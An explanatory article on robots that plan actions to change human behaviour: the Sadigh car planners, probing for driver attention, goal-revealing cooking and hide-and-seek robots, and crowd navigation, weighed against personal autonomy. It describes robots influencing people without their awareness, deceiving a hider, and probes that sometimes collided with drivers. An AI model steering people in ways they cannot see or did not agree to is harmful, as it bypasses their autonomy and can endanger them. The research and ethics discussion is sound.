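# Robots that influence human behaviour: useful coordination or a threat to autonomy?

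## What does it mean for a robot to influence a person?

Robots increasingly work among people, including self-driving cars on public roads, robot arms on factory floors, and machines with faces and voices in hospitals and homes. People respond to what these robots do, and a robot can plan its actions to produce a particular response. Many researchers in human-robot interaction call this planned effect influence. Engineers have developed it to make robots efficient. Ethicists, and some of the same engineers, have asked when it wrongs the person being influenced.

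In the standard example, a self-driving car has to change lanes, but the next lane has no gap big enough. The car edges over the line, the driver behind brakes, and the car moves into the gap that opens. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that produces this manoeuvre and several like it. Their car also blocks two lanes so that a driver moves into a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver goes first. The planner predicted how the driver would react to each possible action and searched for the actions with the best result for the car, so nobody had to program each move individually. A study with human participants suggested that the car could produce the reactions it had planned for.

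### Side effects and chosen influence

A robot among people changes their behaviour whether or not anyone planned it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured one such change in 25,906 road scenarios recorded by the self-driving cars of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. They compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human-driven vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the others, and most of the difference remained when they compared only events at similar speeds. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), so the shorter median gap doesn't show that drivers simply become reckless around robots. Some drivers may be exploiting a car that never blocks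 them, and others may have learned to trust its brakes. Either way, the shorter gaps look like a by-product of cautious driving. They don't seem to help the Waymo cars, which lost more speed after a cut-in than human-driven vehicles did.

Robots that talk have side effects too. Gillet, Vázquez and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction-Shaping Robotics*, describe a game in which a humanoid robot played alongside three people and sometimes admitted to feeling discouraged. The people became more likely to explain their mistakes to each other. Gillet and colleagues study robots that change how other agents treat one another. They point out that many of these effects are not intended by the robot or the researcher, so their use of the word "influence" includes accidental effects.

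The dispute over autonomy mostly concerns influence in a narrower sense, where a robot chooses an action partly because the expected change in a person's behaviour would help it reach its objective. Side effects on behaviour fall outside this sense, though they can still do harm, and a company can be negligent in ignoring them.

Even with cars already on the road, it can be hard to tell from outside whether a car computes how people will react or follows a rule that a designer wrote with their reaction in mind. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview, the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that early Waymo cars would always let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. The company has since made them "confidently assertive", on the grounds that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so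 weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024), Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, said that a car might "nudge a little bit forward" to signal to drivers and pedestrians that it is about to turn. Somebody clearly chose the nudge for its effect on the people watching, but it isn't clear from either interview whether the car computes that effect or just follows a rule.

### The two-part definition

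A planner needs something more exact than "helps it reach its objective". Engineers use a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that they build a robot to maximise, or that they assume a person maximises. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, gave the self-driving car in their driving experiments a very short one:

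$$r_R = -v_H - 10 \cdot [\text{collision}]$$

Here $v_H$ is the speed of the human driver's car, and the bracket equals 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The robot scores higher the slower the person drives. Sagheb and colleagues describe the car's task as keeping the driver to a safe speed, but the formula sets no speed below which slowing the driver further stops raising the score.

They then define influence by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that turns everything an agent has observed so far into its next action. Suppose the robot starts with a policy $\pi^0_R$ and the person with a policy $\pi^0_H$. A new robot policy $\pi'_R$ is influential if two conditions hold:

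$$\mathbb{E}[R_R \mid \pi'_R] > \mathbb{E}[R_R \mid \pi^0_R] \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_H \neq \pi^0_H$$

A robot influences a person when it adopts a new policy, expects more total reward $R_R$ over the whole interaction than it would have earned with its old one, and the person responds to the new policy by changing their own policy $\pi_H$. For example, a robot car first plans to stay in the right lane while an aggressive driver speeds along the left. Under the new policy, it merges in front of that driver, who slows down and drives defensively, and the robot's reward goes up.

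Each condition rules out some cases. The short gaps in front of Waymo cars are a change in human behaviour, but there is no sign that the cars benefit from them, so they fail the reward condition. A robot that finds a quicker route through an empty warehouse earns more reward but doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Influence in this sense can arise only where the robot's success depends on what the person does and the person is willing to adjust to the robot.

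The formal definition is a little looser than the idea behind it. Elsewhere, Sagheb and colleagues write that the change in the person's behaviour raises the robot's performance, but the definition's two conditions do not include this causal link. Suppose a delivery robot switches to a shorter corridor and saves a minute, and a nurse who dislikes meeting it there starts taking the stairs. Both conditions are met, although the nurse's detour did nothing for the robot. The sensible reading is that the change in the person's behaviour must cause the robot's improvement.

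Whether a robot counts as influencing someone also depends on what it is compared with. If other drivers now wait where they used to go, the assertive Waymo influences them compared with the deferential Waymo of a few years ago, but it may not influence them compared with an ordinary human motorist.

The definition does not mention the person's interests, whether they notice the influence, or whether they agreed to it. A car can satisfy it by backing up to let someone through or by holding someone up for its own gain. A robot can also satisfy it by openly giving a person reasons or by threatening them, provided the person changes their behaviour and the robot benefits. This is a reasonable way to define a target for a planner, but it does not distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and Sagheb and colleagues do not offer it as a test for that.

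A robot controls only its own motion, so to influence someone on purpose it also needs a human model, which predicts how the person will act, including how they will respond to the robot. Such a model can be quite simple. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) recorded people in a driving simulator and fitted a linear rule that gives the driver's response as a function of the self-driving car's behaviour. Drivers responded in significantly different ways to a car that yielded, a car that did not, and a car that adjusted to them. Other models treat the person as maximising a reward function of their own, or as having a hidden strategy, such as aggressive or defensive driving, that shifts over time. All of these models simplify human behaviour, and the robot bases its actions on those simplifications.

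### Influence by action and influence by design

Sagheb and colleagues distinguish between influence by action and influence by design. In the first, the robot chooses its behaviour to guide people. In the second, features such as the robot's appearance, posture or apparent gender influence them.

A robot can influence a person by how and when it moves, and sometimes by blocking their way. In a simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a self-driving car first probes how fast a human driver wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car waits until both vehicles approach the widest gap in the neighbouring lane, then brakes and blocks the driver, who changes lanes. Robots in factories and homes can influence people more gently. For example, the way a robot arm passes an object affects how a person grasps it.

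A robot may also influence people to learn what they are trying to do, rather than to gain speed or space. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. Pancakes and muffins begin with much the same steps, so a robot helper that only watches a cook may take a long time to work out which one the cook is making. Their robot instead chooses actions that bring the cook sooner to a point where the recipes diverge, so that the cook's next move reveals the goal. The cook then doesn't have to answer a string of questions. Ghose and colleagues used the same method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot steered the person hiding towards revealing moves and caught them sooner. Since the method is the same in both cases, whether it benefits the person depends on the task.

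Designers can shape a robot's influence before anyone meets it. Waymo's driverless cars have a warm voice that reminds passengers to check that the way is clear before they get out. The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil, who generally enjoys the rides, told NPR that the voice has an "inhuman friendliness". *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, 2025) discusses robots that smile to appear approachable or hesitate before acting to give people time to react. Such cues can trigger entrenched social instincts, so people may respond to the robot as if it were human.

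Hesitation is hard to place in this division because it is a matter of timing but affects people much as a facial expression does. It may help to consider how the effect reaches the person. Braking in front of someone changes what they can safely do, while a smile changes how they feel about the robot without changing their options. The two-part definition fits influence by action better, because a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a friendly face is not part of that rule.

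### "Manipulate" in engineering and in ethics

Engineers often write "manipulate" where they could have written "change". For Sagheb and colleagues, a robot influences people when it improves its own performance "while manipulating the human's behavior". *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), a paper on reducing congestion, notes that a self-driving car that optimises its reward can "implicitly manipulate" what a human-driven car does. The next sentence observes that the human-driven car can likewise influence the self-driving one, as though the two verbs were interchangeable. No accusation is meant in either place. (Roboticists also use "manipulation" for a robot arm's handling of objects, which has no bearing on this dispute.)

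When ethicists say that a robot influences someone, they usually do mean it as an accusation. They want to protect personal autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act for reasons of their own. Engineers also use the word "autonomous" for a machine that runs without an operator. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and homes, then took their findings to six experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology. They distinguish autonomy, which concerns thinking and deciding, from agency, which in their scheme concerns physical freedom. They list manipulation as a threat to autonomy and include both persuasion and nudging, which means changing how a robot presents choices in order to shift behaviour without removing options. They worry particularly about a robot that promotes its manufacturer's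 interests without the user noticing.

Abbo and colleagues describe autonomy as thinking free from the influence of external agents. Taken literally, that would make every adviser a threat, but someone who weighs a friend's argument loses no autonomy, whether they accept or reject it. Abbo and colleagues also left transport robots out of their review, so it did not cover a car that blocks a lane. In their scheme, this might count as a physical constraint, and so as a matter of agency.

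Stronger language appears in work on care for older people. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes Misselhorn and colleagues, who in 2013 objected to a robot seal whose appeal depends on people attributing to it feelings it does not have. They called this emotional manipulation by the designer and an offence against the person's rational nature, because it works only while rational reflection is suspended. But even writers on ethics use the word "manipulation" in different ways. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) holds that manipulation is not inherently unethical, and distinguishes manipulation that designers build into a robot's goals from manipulation that emerges when a robot's model of its user puts too much weight on comfort or agreement.

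When an engineer writes that a robot manipulates a driver, meaning only that it influences the driver, an ethicist may read this as an admission of wrongdoing. An engineer may also dismiss a serious complaint about manipulation because every interactive robot does it. The simplest solution is to use "influence" as the neutral term and "manipulation" for influence that wrongs a person by the way it works on their decisions. Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, but these definitions keep that disagreement about conduct separate from confusion over vocabulary.

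### Coordination or control

One argument for letting robots influence people is that it helps the two coordinate. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles, predicting where they will go and keeping out of their way, is physically safe, but other people find it timid and hard to read. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) argue that because drivers respond to the car anyway, their responses create "an opportunity for coordination". At a four-way stop, for example, drivers settle who goes first by creeping forward or hanging back, each acting partly to influence the other. A robot that could not do this would be a worse partner. If robots are bound to affect people, it also seems more responsible for designers to predict and regulate the effects. Sagheb and colleagues argue for this, and warn that cars which repeatedly merge in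 front of people may make those people drive more aggressively.

Sagheb and colleagues model the robot, the person and the road together as an underactuated system, meaning one with fewer controls than moving parts. In an overhead crane, for example, the operator drives the trolley, and the load swings below it. The person corresponds to the load in the robot's planning problem, because the robot influences their behaviour indirectly, through its own motion. Critics of this kind of influence can fairly say that the model treats someone with reasons of their own as a thing to be controlled. Berzuk also raises the problem of consent, since it is doubtful whether people can be informed well enough to agree to influence that works through their social instincts.

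A defender can answer that the mathematics is only a way of predicting people, which considerate drivers do to each other all the time. Predicting someone doesn't seem to wrong them, but a considerate driver also cares how things turn out for the other person. A robot's planner takes that into account only if a designer has put it into the reward function. Some engineers share this worry. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that self-driving cars are starting to become more aggressive as their planners draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another.

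The driver who brakes for the merging car fits either description. She brakes for a good reason, since a car is entering her lane and she wants to avoid hitting it, but the car moved over to give her that reason.

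## How does a robot plan actions that change what a person does?

To make another driver brake by moving over, a car's planner must predict her reaction before the car moves. A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles cannot do this. In heavy traffic, it finds no gap and waits because it does not predict that drivers will make room for the car. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes treating drivers this way as the industry's common assumption. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016 instead accounts for the driver's reaction as it searches for a plan.

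### The nested optimisation

The planner starts from a model of how the two cars move. A state $x$ lists the position, heading and speed of each car. The robot controls its own steering and acceleration, $u_R$, and the person controls hers, $u_H$. Together these determine the state a moment later:

$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The robot sets only one of the two controls and has to predict the other. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver roughly maximises a reward function of her own, a weighted sum of features of the situation:

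$$r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H)$$

The features $\phi$ measure how close she is to the edge of the road and to the middle of her lane, how far her speed is from the limit, whether her car is pointing along the road, and how close she is to another car. The weights $w$ set how much each feature counts relative to the others.

Nobody can read these weights off a driver directly, so the researchers estimated them from demonstrations, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse method starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator among several self-driving cars on fixed routes. They assumed that this person was not a perfect maximiser, but was more likely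 to drive in ways that scored well:

$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)\big)}{\int \exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde{u}_H)\big)\, d\tilde{u}_H}$$

Here $x_0$ is the present state, $R_H$ is the sum of $r_H$ over the next few moments, and the integral covers everything the driver could have done. The method picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For instance, a driver who always brakes well short of the car ahead will get a heavy weight on avoiding collisions.

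Once it has the weights, the planner can work out what the driver would do in response to any plan of the robot's, if she maximised her reward exactly. This is her best response:

$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

The robot then chooses the plan that scores highest on its own reward function $R_R$, given that response:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

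In the last formula, the robot's plan $u_R$ appears on its own, because the robot's motion affects its score directly, and again inside $u_H^*$, because that motion also changes what the driver does. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle solves the same problem with $u_H$ held fixed, so it cannot find a plan that scores well because of how she reacts.

One maximisation sits inside the other, and this makes the problem slow to solve. For every plan the robot considers, the planner has to solve the driver's problem as well. To speed this up, Sadigh and colleagues calculate how the robot's score changes when its plan changes slightly:

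$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The difficult factor is $\partial u_H^* / \partial u_R$, the amount by which the driver's response shifts when the robot's plan shifts. There is no ready formula for $u_H^*$, but at her best response the driver cannot improve her score by any small change, so the slope of $R_H$ there is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

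$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

Suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second and equally dislikes differing in speed from the robot car ahead, so that $R_H = -(v_H - 30)^2 - (v_H - v_R)^2$. Her best speed is halfway between 30 and the robot's speed, so she slows by half a metre per second for every metre per second that the robot slows. The formula gives the same ratio of ½, since the second derivative is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2. If the robot's reward function favours slowing her down, the planner can use this ratio to calculate how much to brake.

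The robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, observes what the driver does, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. If the driver fails to brake, the next plan starts from her car's actual position, which helps only if there is still room to react.

### A merge in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a robot car in the right-hand lane can wait or merge in front of a driver on the left, who can yield or hold her speed. The car's decision depends on which response it predicts.

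| Robot | Driver | Robot's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Merges | Yields | +2 | −1 |
| Merges | Holds speed | −10 | −10 |

A planner that assumes the driver will hold a constant speed scores merging at −10 and waiting at 0, so the robot waits. A planner that assumes a best response first compares the driver's own scores. If the robot merges, she gets −1 for yielding and −10 for holding her speed, so the planner predicts that she will yield. Merging then scores +2 for the robot, and it merges. The two planners have the same reward function and face the same situation, but they use different models of the driver.

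The second planner relies on the driver noticing. If she is looking at her phone, she holds her speed whatever the robot does. Let $p$ be the chance of this. The robot's expected score from merging is

$$2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$$

which is above zero only while $p$ is below 1/6, or about 17%. With a higher chance of distraction than that, the robot does better to wait.

The threshold leaves out the driver's score. At $p = 0.1$ the robot expects +0.8 from merging and merges, but the driver's expected score is −1.9, so their combined expected score is lower than if the robot had waited. If the robot maximised the sum of both scores, it would merge only when $p$ was below 1/21. A designer can include the driver's score in $R_R$, but the nested optimisation does not require it.

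### Leader and follower

Sadigh and colleagues decided against modelling two drivers as players in a game, each reasoning about what the other will do, although this is a natural way to describe how drivers influence each other. Neither driver knows the other's reward function, and solving such a game takes far too much computation for a moving car. The researchers also doubted that the model describes people well, since people do not solve games in everyday tasks. Such a game can also have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

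The merging example has two equilibria, which are outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own action. Either the robot merges and the driver yields, or the driver holds her speed and the robot waits. Game theory does not determine which one will happen.

The 2016 planner settles this by assuming that the driver takes the robot's plan as given and chooses her best response, while the robot chooses its plan by predicting that response. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, with the robot as leader. In the example, the robot gains 2 points by leading. If the driver could commit first to holding her speed, the robot's best response would be to wait, and she would score 0 instead of −1.

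The model even treats the driver as if she had seen the robot's plan in advance. Sadigh and colleagues defend this by arguing that the plan covers such a short time that a driver can extrapolate it from how the car is already moving. They accept that the model would not work well in adversarial situations. A driver who speeds up to close the gap, so that the robot will give up, is trying to lead, and the model cannot represent that. Assuming that a person makes the best response is only one of several ways to model her, and a robot that used another would choose different actions.

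Because the follower's response depends on the leader's plan, the planner can treat it in the same way as the physics of the road. It enters a plan into the model, which predicts the motion of both cars. The robot is then the only decision-maker in the calculation, steering its own car directly and the other car through the driver's predicted response. Engineers call such a system underactuated, like a crane whose operator moves the load by moving the trolley. Unlike the crane's load, which swings because of gravity, the driver brakes because she would rather lose a little time than crash. The robot steers her through her preferences, so it could not do so if she had none or acted on them at random.

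### What the planner did, and how drivers responded

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner in three situations. In each, they gave the car an ordinary reward function for driving fast and avoiding collisions, then added a term that rewarded a particular effect on the human driver.

On a highway, the two cars were in neighbouring lanes and the added term penalised the square of the human's speed. The robot moved in front of the human's car, predicting that the driver would brake. In the second situation, the robot started ahead of the person in the same lane, and the term rewarded the robot for the person's position to the left or to the right. The robot straddled two lanes, leaving the third open. At a four-way stop, where the person was meant to cross first, the robot backed up slightly. The model does not represent signalling. Presumably backing up works in the model because a car that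 is moving away lowers the predicted risk of a collision, which makes going first the driver's best response.

The researchers say that these behaviours emerged from the optimisation. That is true of the manoeuvres but not of the aims, since a designer had written "slow this driver down" into the reward function. But the researchers also ran the planner with no such term, asking the car only to reach its goal quickly. The car still merged ahead of the human, and its plan relied on her braking. A poster about the work by Sadigh and colleagues shows that when the planner treated her as a moving obstacle instead, it planned conservatively and merged behind her. The run without the term matters more for any argument about autonomy, because it shows that a robot can influence people without anyone having asked for it, as long as it has an ordinary goal and a model of how people react to its actions.

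Simulated drivers who follow the model exactly will do what it predicts, so the researchers tested whether real people would too. They recruited ten licensed drivers, two women and eight men, each with at least two years' experience. The participants drove in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The robot car's reward function included the added term only some of the time.

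The drivers responded as planned in all three situations. On the highway, their squared speed was significantly lower when the robot was trying to slow them (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them. In the lane-blocking test, drivers went further left when the robot's reward favoured left and further right when it favoured right (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 overall). At the intersection, significantly more drivers went first when the robot planned for them to do so (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). They typically crossed second when the robot used the ordinary reward function.

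Such large test statistics leave little doubt that the effect was real for these ten people in this simulator. A model fitted to one person's driving predicted the direction of other people's responses. On the highway they slowed down, but their speeds did not match those of the ideal simulated driver. A crash in a simulator hurts no one, so the study can't show how people would react to a real car cutting in front of them. It also measured whether the robot got the response it had planned for, not whether the drivers were better or worse off.

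Each test had one robot and one person. Extending the method to several people is hard because every driver responds to every other. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* applies the method to the capacity of whole roads. It simplifies the problem by having each self-driving car plan for its influence on a single human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. In a longer version of the 2016 work, Sadigh and colleagues (2018) report that a robot that plans for its influence on a person is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

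### Probing: acting to find out about a person

In the merging example, the robot must estimate $p$, the chance that the driver alongside is distracted. A single model fitted in advance cannot supply this estimate for each particular driver, because some drivers never brake for a merging car, others gladly make room, and the same driver may behave differently when her phone rings.

Attentive and distracted drivers look much alike on an empty stretch of lane, where nothing happens that would make them behave differently, so a robot car can learn little about a driver's attention just by watching her. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) therefore has the car provoke a reaction. The car edges towards the other lane or brakes a little, and the planner uses the driver's reaction to estimate how attentive she is. This is usually called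 probing. It is an unusual form of influence because the driver's braking may be useful to the robot only as evidence.

The robot keeps a set of probabilities, called a belief, over the possible hidden states of the driver. Write $\varphi$ for the hidden state, such as "attentive" or "distracted", and $b_t(\varphi)$ for its probability at time $t$. After each action $u_H$ by the driver, the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

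$$b_{t+1}(\varphi) \propto b_t(\varphi) \cdot P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \varphi)$$

States of mind that made her action likely gain probability, and the others lose it. To measure how uncertain the belief still is, the researchers used entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\varphi} b(\varphi) \log b(\varphi)$$

With two possibilities, entropy is highest when they are equally likely and falls to zero when one of them is certain. The robot's reward at each step is the fall in entropy, plus a share of its ordinary reward:

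$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda \cdot r_{\text{goal}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the ordinary reward counts. Without that reward, the car would treat the driver purely as something to experiment on, and it would have reason to seek near-collisions if it learned a great deal from them.

In the merge example, suppose the driver has a 20% chance of being distracted. This is above the 1/6 threshold, so the robot waits and scores 0. Now suppose the robot can first edge towards the line, and that an attentive driver eases off 90% of the time when she sees this, while a distracted driver does so 20% of the time. If the driver eases off, the chance that she is distracted drops to about 5%, and the robot can merge. If she doesn't, the chance rises to 67%, and the robot stays put. On average, the nudge reduces the entropy of the robot's belief about the driver from 0.72 bits to 0.45.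 Staying in its lane would have left the entropy at 0.72, because both kinds of driver behave alike in that case. The nudge also raises the robot's expected score from 0 to 1.04, minus any penalty for the nudge.

However, reducing entropy does not always increase the reward much. Suppose the chance that the driver is distracted is only 2%. Finding out for certain would still lower the entropy, but it would hardly improve the robot's score, because the robot was going to merge anyway. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal. They had no settled way of deciding how much probing is worth doing, and chose $\lambda$ by experiment.

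### The eight-driver study

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with two driver models, one attentive and one distracted. Both used a reward function learned from demonstrations, but the distracted model put less weight on avoiding collisions. The planner found probes for three situations. On a highway, the robot car nudged into the driver's lane or, when she was following it, braked in front of her. At an intersection, it inched forward. These probes were informative because the two models predicted very different reactions to each one.

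Eight people aged 21 to 26, two women and six men, then drove against the robot in the simulator. The researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions in some runs, and to play a game on a mobile phone in others. The robot either probed, or only avoided collisions and updated its belief from what it happened to observe. Every participant drove in all four combinations, and the researchers varied the order.

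Overall, the robot assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver really was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was on the phone. Probing improved the estimates by raising this probability for attentive drivers and lowering it for distracted ones, and all the differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The drivers' trajectories explain the improvement, because attentive drivers kept a larger distance or stopped when the robot probed, and distracted drivers did not. When the robot only watched, the two groups drove much more alike.

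When the robot found that the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply in front of her, and at the intersection stopped or even reversed to make room. In the experiments, however, the robot's ordinary reward function was not enough to keep it safe. It sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it.

Some probes also help the person. In one simulation, the robot needed to know whether the driver beside it wanted to merge into its lane. It slowed down and shifted away from her, which made room for her. If she wanted to merge, her best response was now to start moving over, so the robot could infer her intention from whether she did. She completed the merge sooner than she would have beside a robot that only watched, even though the reward function gave the robot no incentive to help her.

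The researchers' model assumes that a driver's hidden state stays fixed. They note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive because the robot probes her, in which case the probe would change what it was meant to measure, but they did not test this. The study measured the accuracy of the robot's estimates, not how drivers feel about being probed or whether they would consent to it. The researchers warned that "people might not always react positively".

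### When watching gives the wrong answer

Passive observation can mislead a robot, not just slow its learning, if the robot itself is holding the person back. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* simulates a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is stuck behind a self-driving car going at 20. If the self-driving car only observes, it sees the driver following at its own speed, and after 50 seconds it estimates the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second. If it probes, its estimate is 23.56.

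The robot here probes slightly differently from the one in the 2016 study. It chooses the action it expects to change its belief the most, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, rather than the one that minimises entropy. It alternates five seconds of probing with five seconds of watching. With the better estimate, the robot recognises a driver who would like to go faster and carries out the blocking manoeuvre that sends the driver into the faster lane, where the driver's speed rises by about 20%. The passive robot never starts the manoeuvre because it estimates that no driver wants to go faster.

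In a second simulation, both cars are in a lane that is about to end. The robot has to open a gap in the next lane for the driver behind it, so it must estimate how large a gap that driver wants. It estimates about 48 metres by probing and about 109 by only watching. Real drivers at that speed on a Los Angeles highway keep an average gap of about 42 metres. The probing robot therefore slows down less to make the gap, and the disturbance to the traffic behind is 38% smaller. So probing can benefit the people being probed and others around them. However, the simulated drivers followed a standard formula for how cars follow each other, which does not account for annoyance.

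### Leading people to a revealing choice

On the road, a probe provokes a reaction within seconds. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot steers the cook over several turns towards a choice that reveals the cook's goal. They call this a critical decision point, a state in which people with different goals would take different next actions.

To find these points, the robot needs a list of possible goals and, for each goal $g$, a prediction $\bar{\pi}_g$ of how likely a person pursuing it is to take each next action. The score of a state $s$, given the history $h$ of what has happened so far, is the total disagreement between these predictions:

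$$M(s, h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s, h),\ \bar{\pi}_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s, h)\big)$$

$D$ is any symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If every goal calls for the same next step, the score is zero and the robot will learn nothing by watching. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the state counts as a critical decision point.

The robot then looks several turns ahead, alternating its own moves with the cook's likely replies, and picks the move that best combines progress on the meal with information about the cook's goal. It often does the chores that many recipes share. Suppose the robot has narrowed the goal to oatmeal or parfait. It fetches a spoon, which both need. The cook's next step is to fetch either salt or sugar, and sugar means parfait. Because the robot has already fetched the spoon, the cook has to make a move that reveals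 the goal sooner. This depends on the experiment's rule that nobody can repeat an action or skip a turn.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 recipes with an average of 18.7 steps. In simulation, their robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The robot and its partner needed an average of 0.70 extra steps to finish the meal, compared with 7.02 for a version of the 2016 probing method and 11.0 for a method that only updated its belief and helped with the likeliest recipe. In one trial, where the dish was a kale and tomato smoothie, the robot running the 2016 method fetched an onion. According to Ghose and colleagues, that method picks whichever action narrows the robot's belief fastest, even if it narrows towards the wrong dish. This is a fair criticism of the method as a kitchen helper, but it doesn't show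 that the method fails on the road, since Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to a task with turns, recipes and far more possible goals than the two driver types in the original study.

The hide-and-seek version is less gentle. The person hiding follows one of several secret routes and tries to evade the seeker if it comes into view. The seeker robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a critical decision point, then slips out of sight. Thinking the danger has passed, the hider returns to the planned route, and the robot sees which one it is. In a laboratory test with real robots, the seeker took about 27 time steps to catch the hider. It took 39 more steps when it explored at random and 24 more when it simply tried to get close.

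The planning is much the same in both cases, but only the seeker's plan depends on the other person not understanding it. If the hider knew what the seeker was doing, they would stop returning to the route. The cook could know what the robot was doing and carry on as before, or could say "parfait" and spare them both the effort.

Little of the evidence comes from real people. The simulated cooks and hiders followed scripts, and in the trials with physical robots one of the researchers played the human. The method also assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep to one goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, drops the single-goal assumption for cooks who switch dishes partway through. Its robot also takes broadly useful actions and leaves the cook those that serve only a few of the remaining goals, so that the cook's next action reveals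 the new dish.

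## What is gained when robots influence people, and who bears the cost?

The best argument for letting robots influence people is that robots that don't try to can get stuck in crowds. Such a robot predicts where each person will walk and plans to keep clear of all of them, so it stops moving if the crowd is dense enough.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. The robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot halts or makes needless detours, usually when a workable path exists.

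Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of where people will walk cannot by themselves stop a robot from getting stuck in a crowd. Some engineers had tried to sharpen these predictions because the range of places where each person might be grows as the robot looks further ahead, and within a few seconds these ranges overlap and fill the room. But suppose three friends are walking side by side down a corridor, and a robot coming the other way knows exactly where each of them would walk if it were not there. The gaps between them are too narrow, so the robot still finds no way through. In practice, the friends would shift a little and let it pass. People in crowds make room for each other, and a gap often opens only when somebody walks towards it.

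Trautman's planner therefore predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's own. Write $f^R$ for the robot's path, $f^1, \dots, f^n$ for the people's paths, and $z$ for what the robot has observed so far:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) \propto \psi(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n) \prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z)$$

The product on the right contains a separate prediction for the robot and each person, and $\psi$ links these predictions. For every pair of paths at every moment, $\psi$ contributes a factor $1 - \alpha e^{-d/2h^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that margin counts. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and, if $\alpha$ is near 1, falls towards zero as they approach a collision. The robot finds the most probable set of paths for the whole crowd, takes the first step along its own, then recalculates.

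The merging car picked its own best plan and left the driver to respond, whereas in Trautman's model the robot and the people around it adjust their paths to each other, so both give something up. But the robot still heads towards a gap that it expects people to open.

### Trials in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs through lunchtime crowds at the California Institute of Technology. A robot about the size of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat, had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Signs on the doors warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them what to do. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

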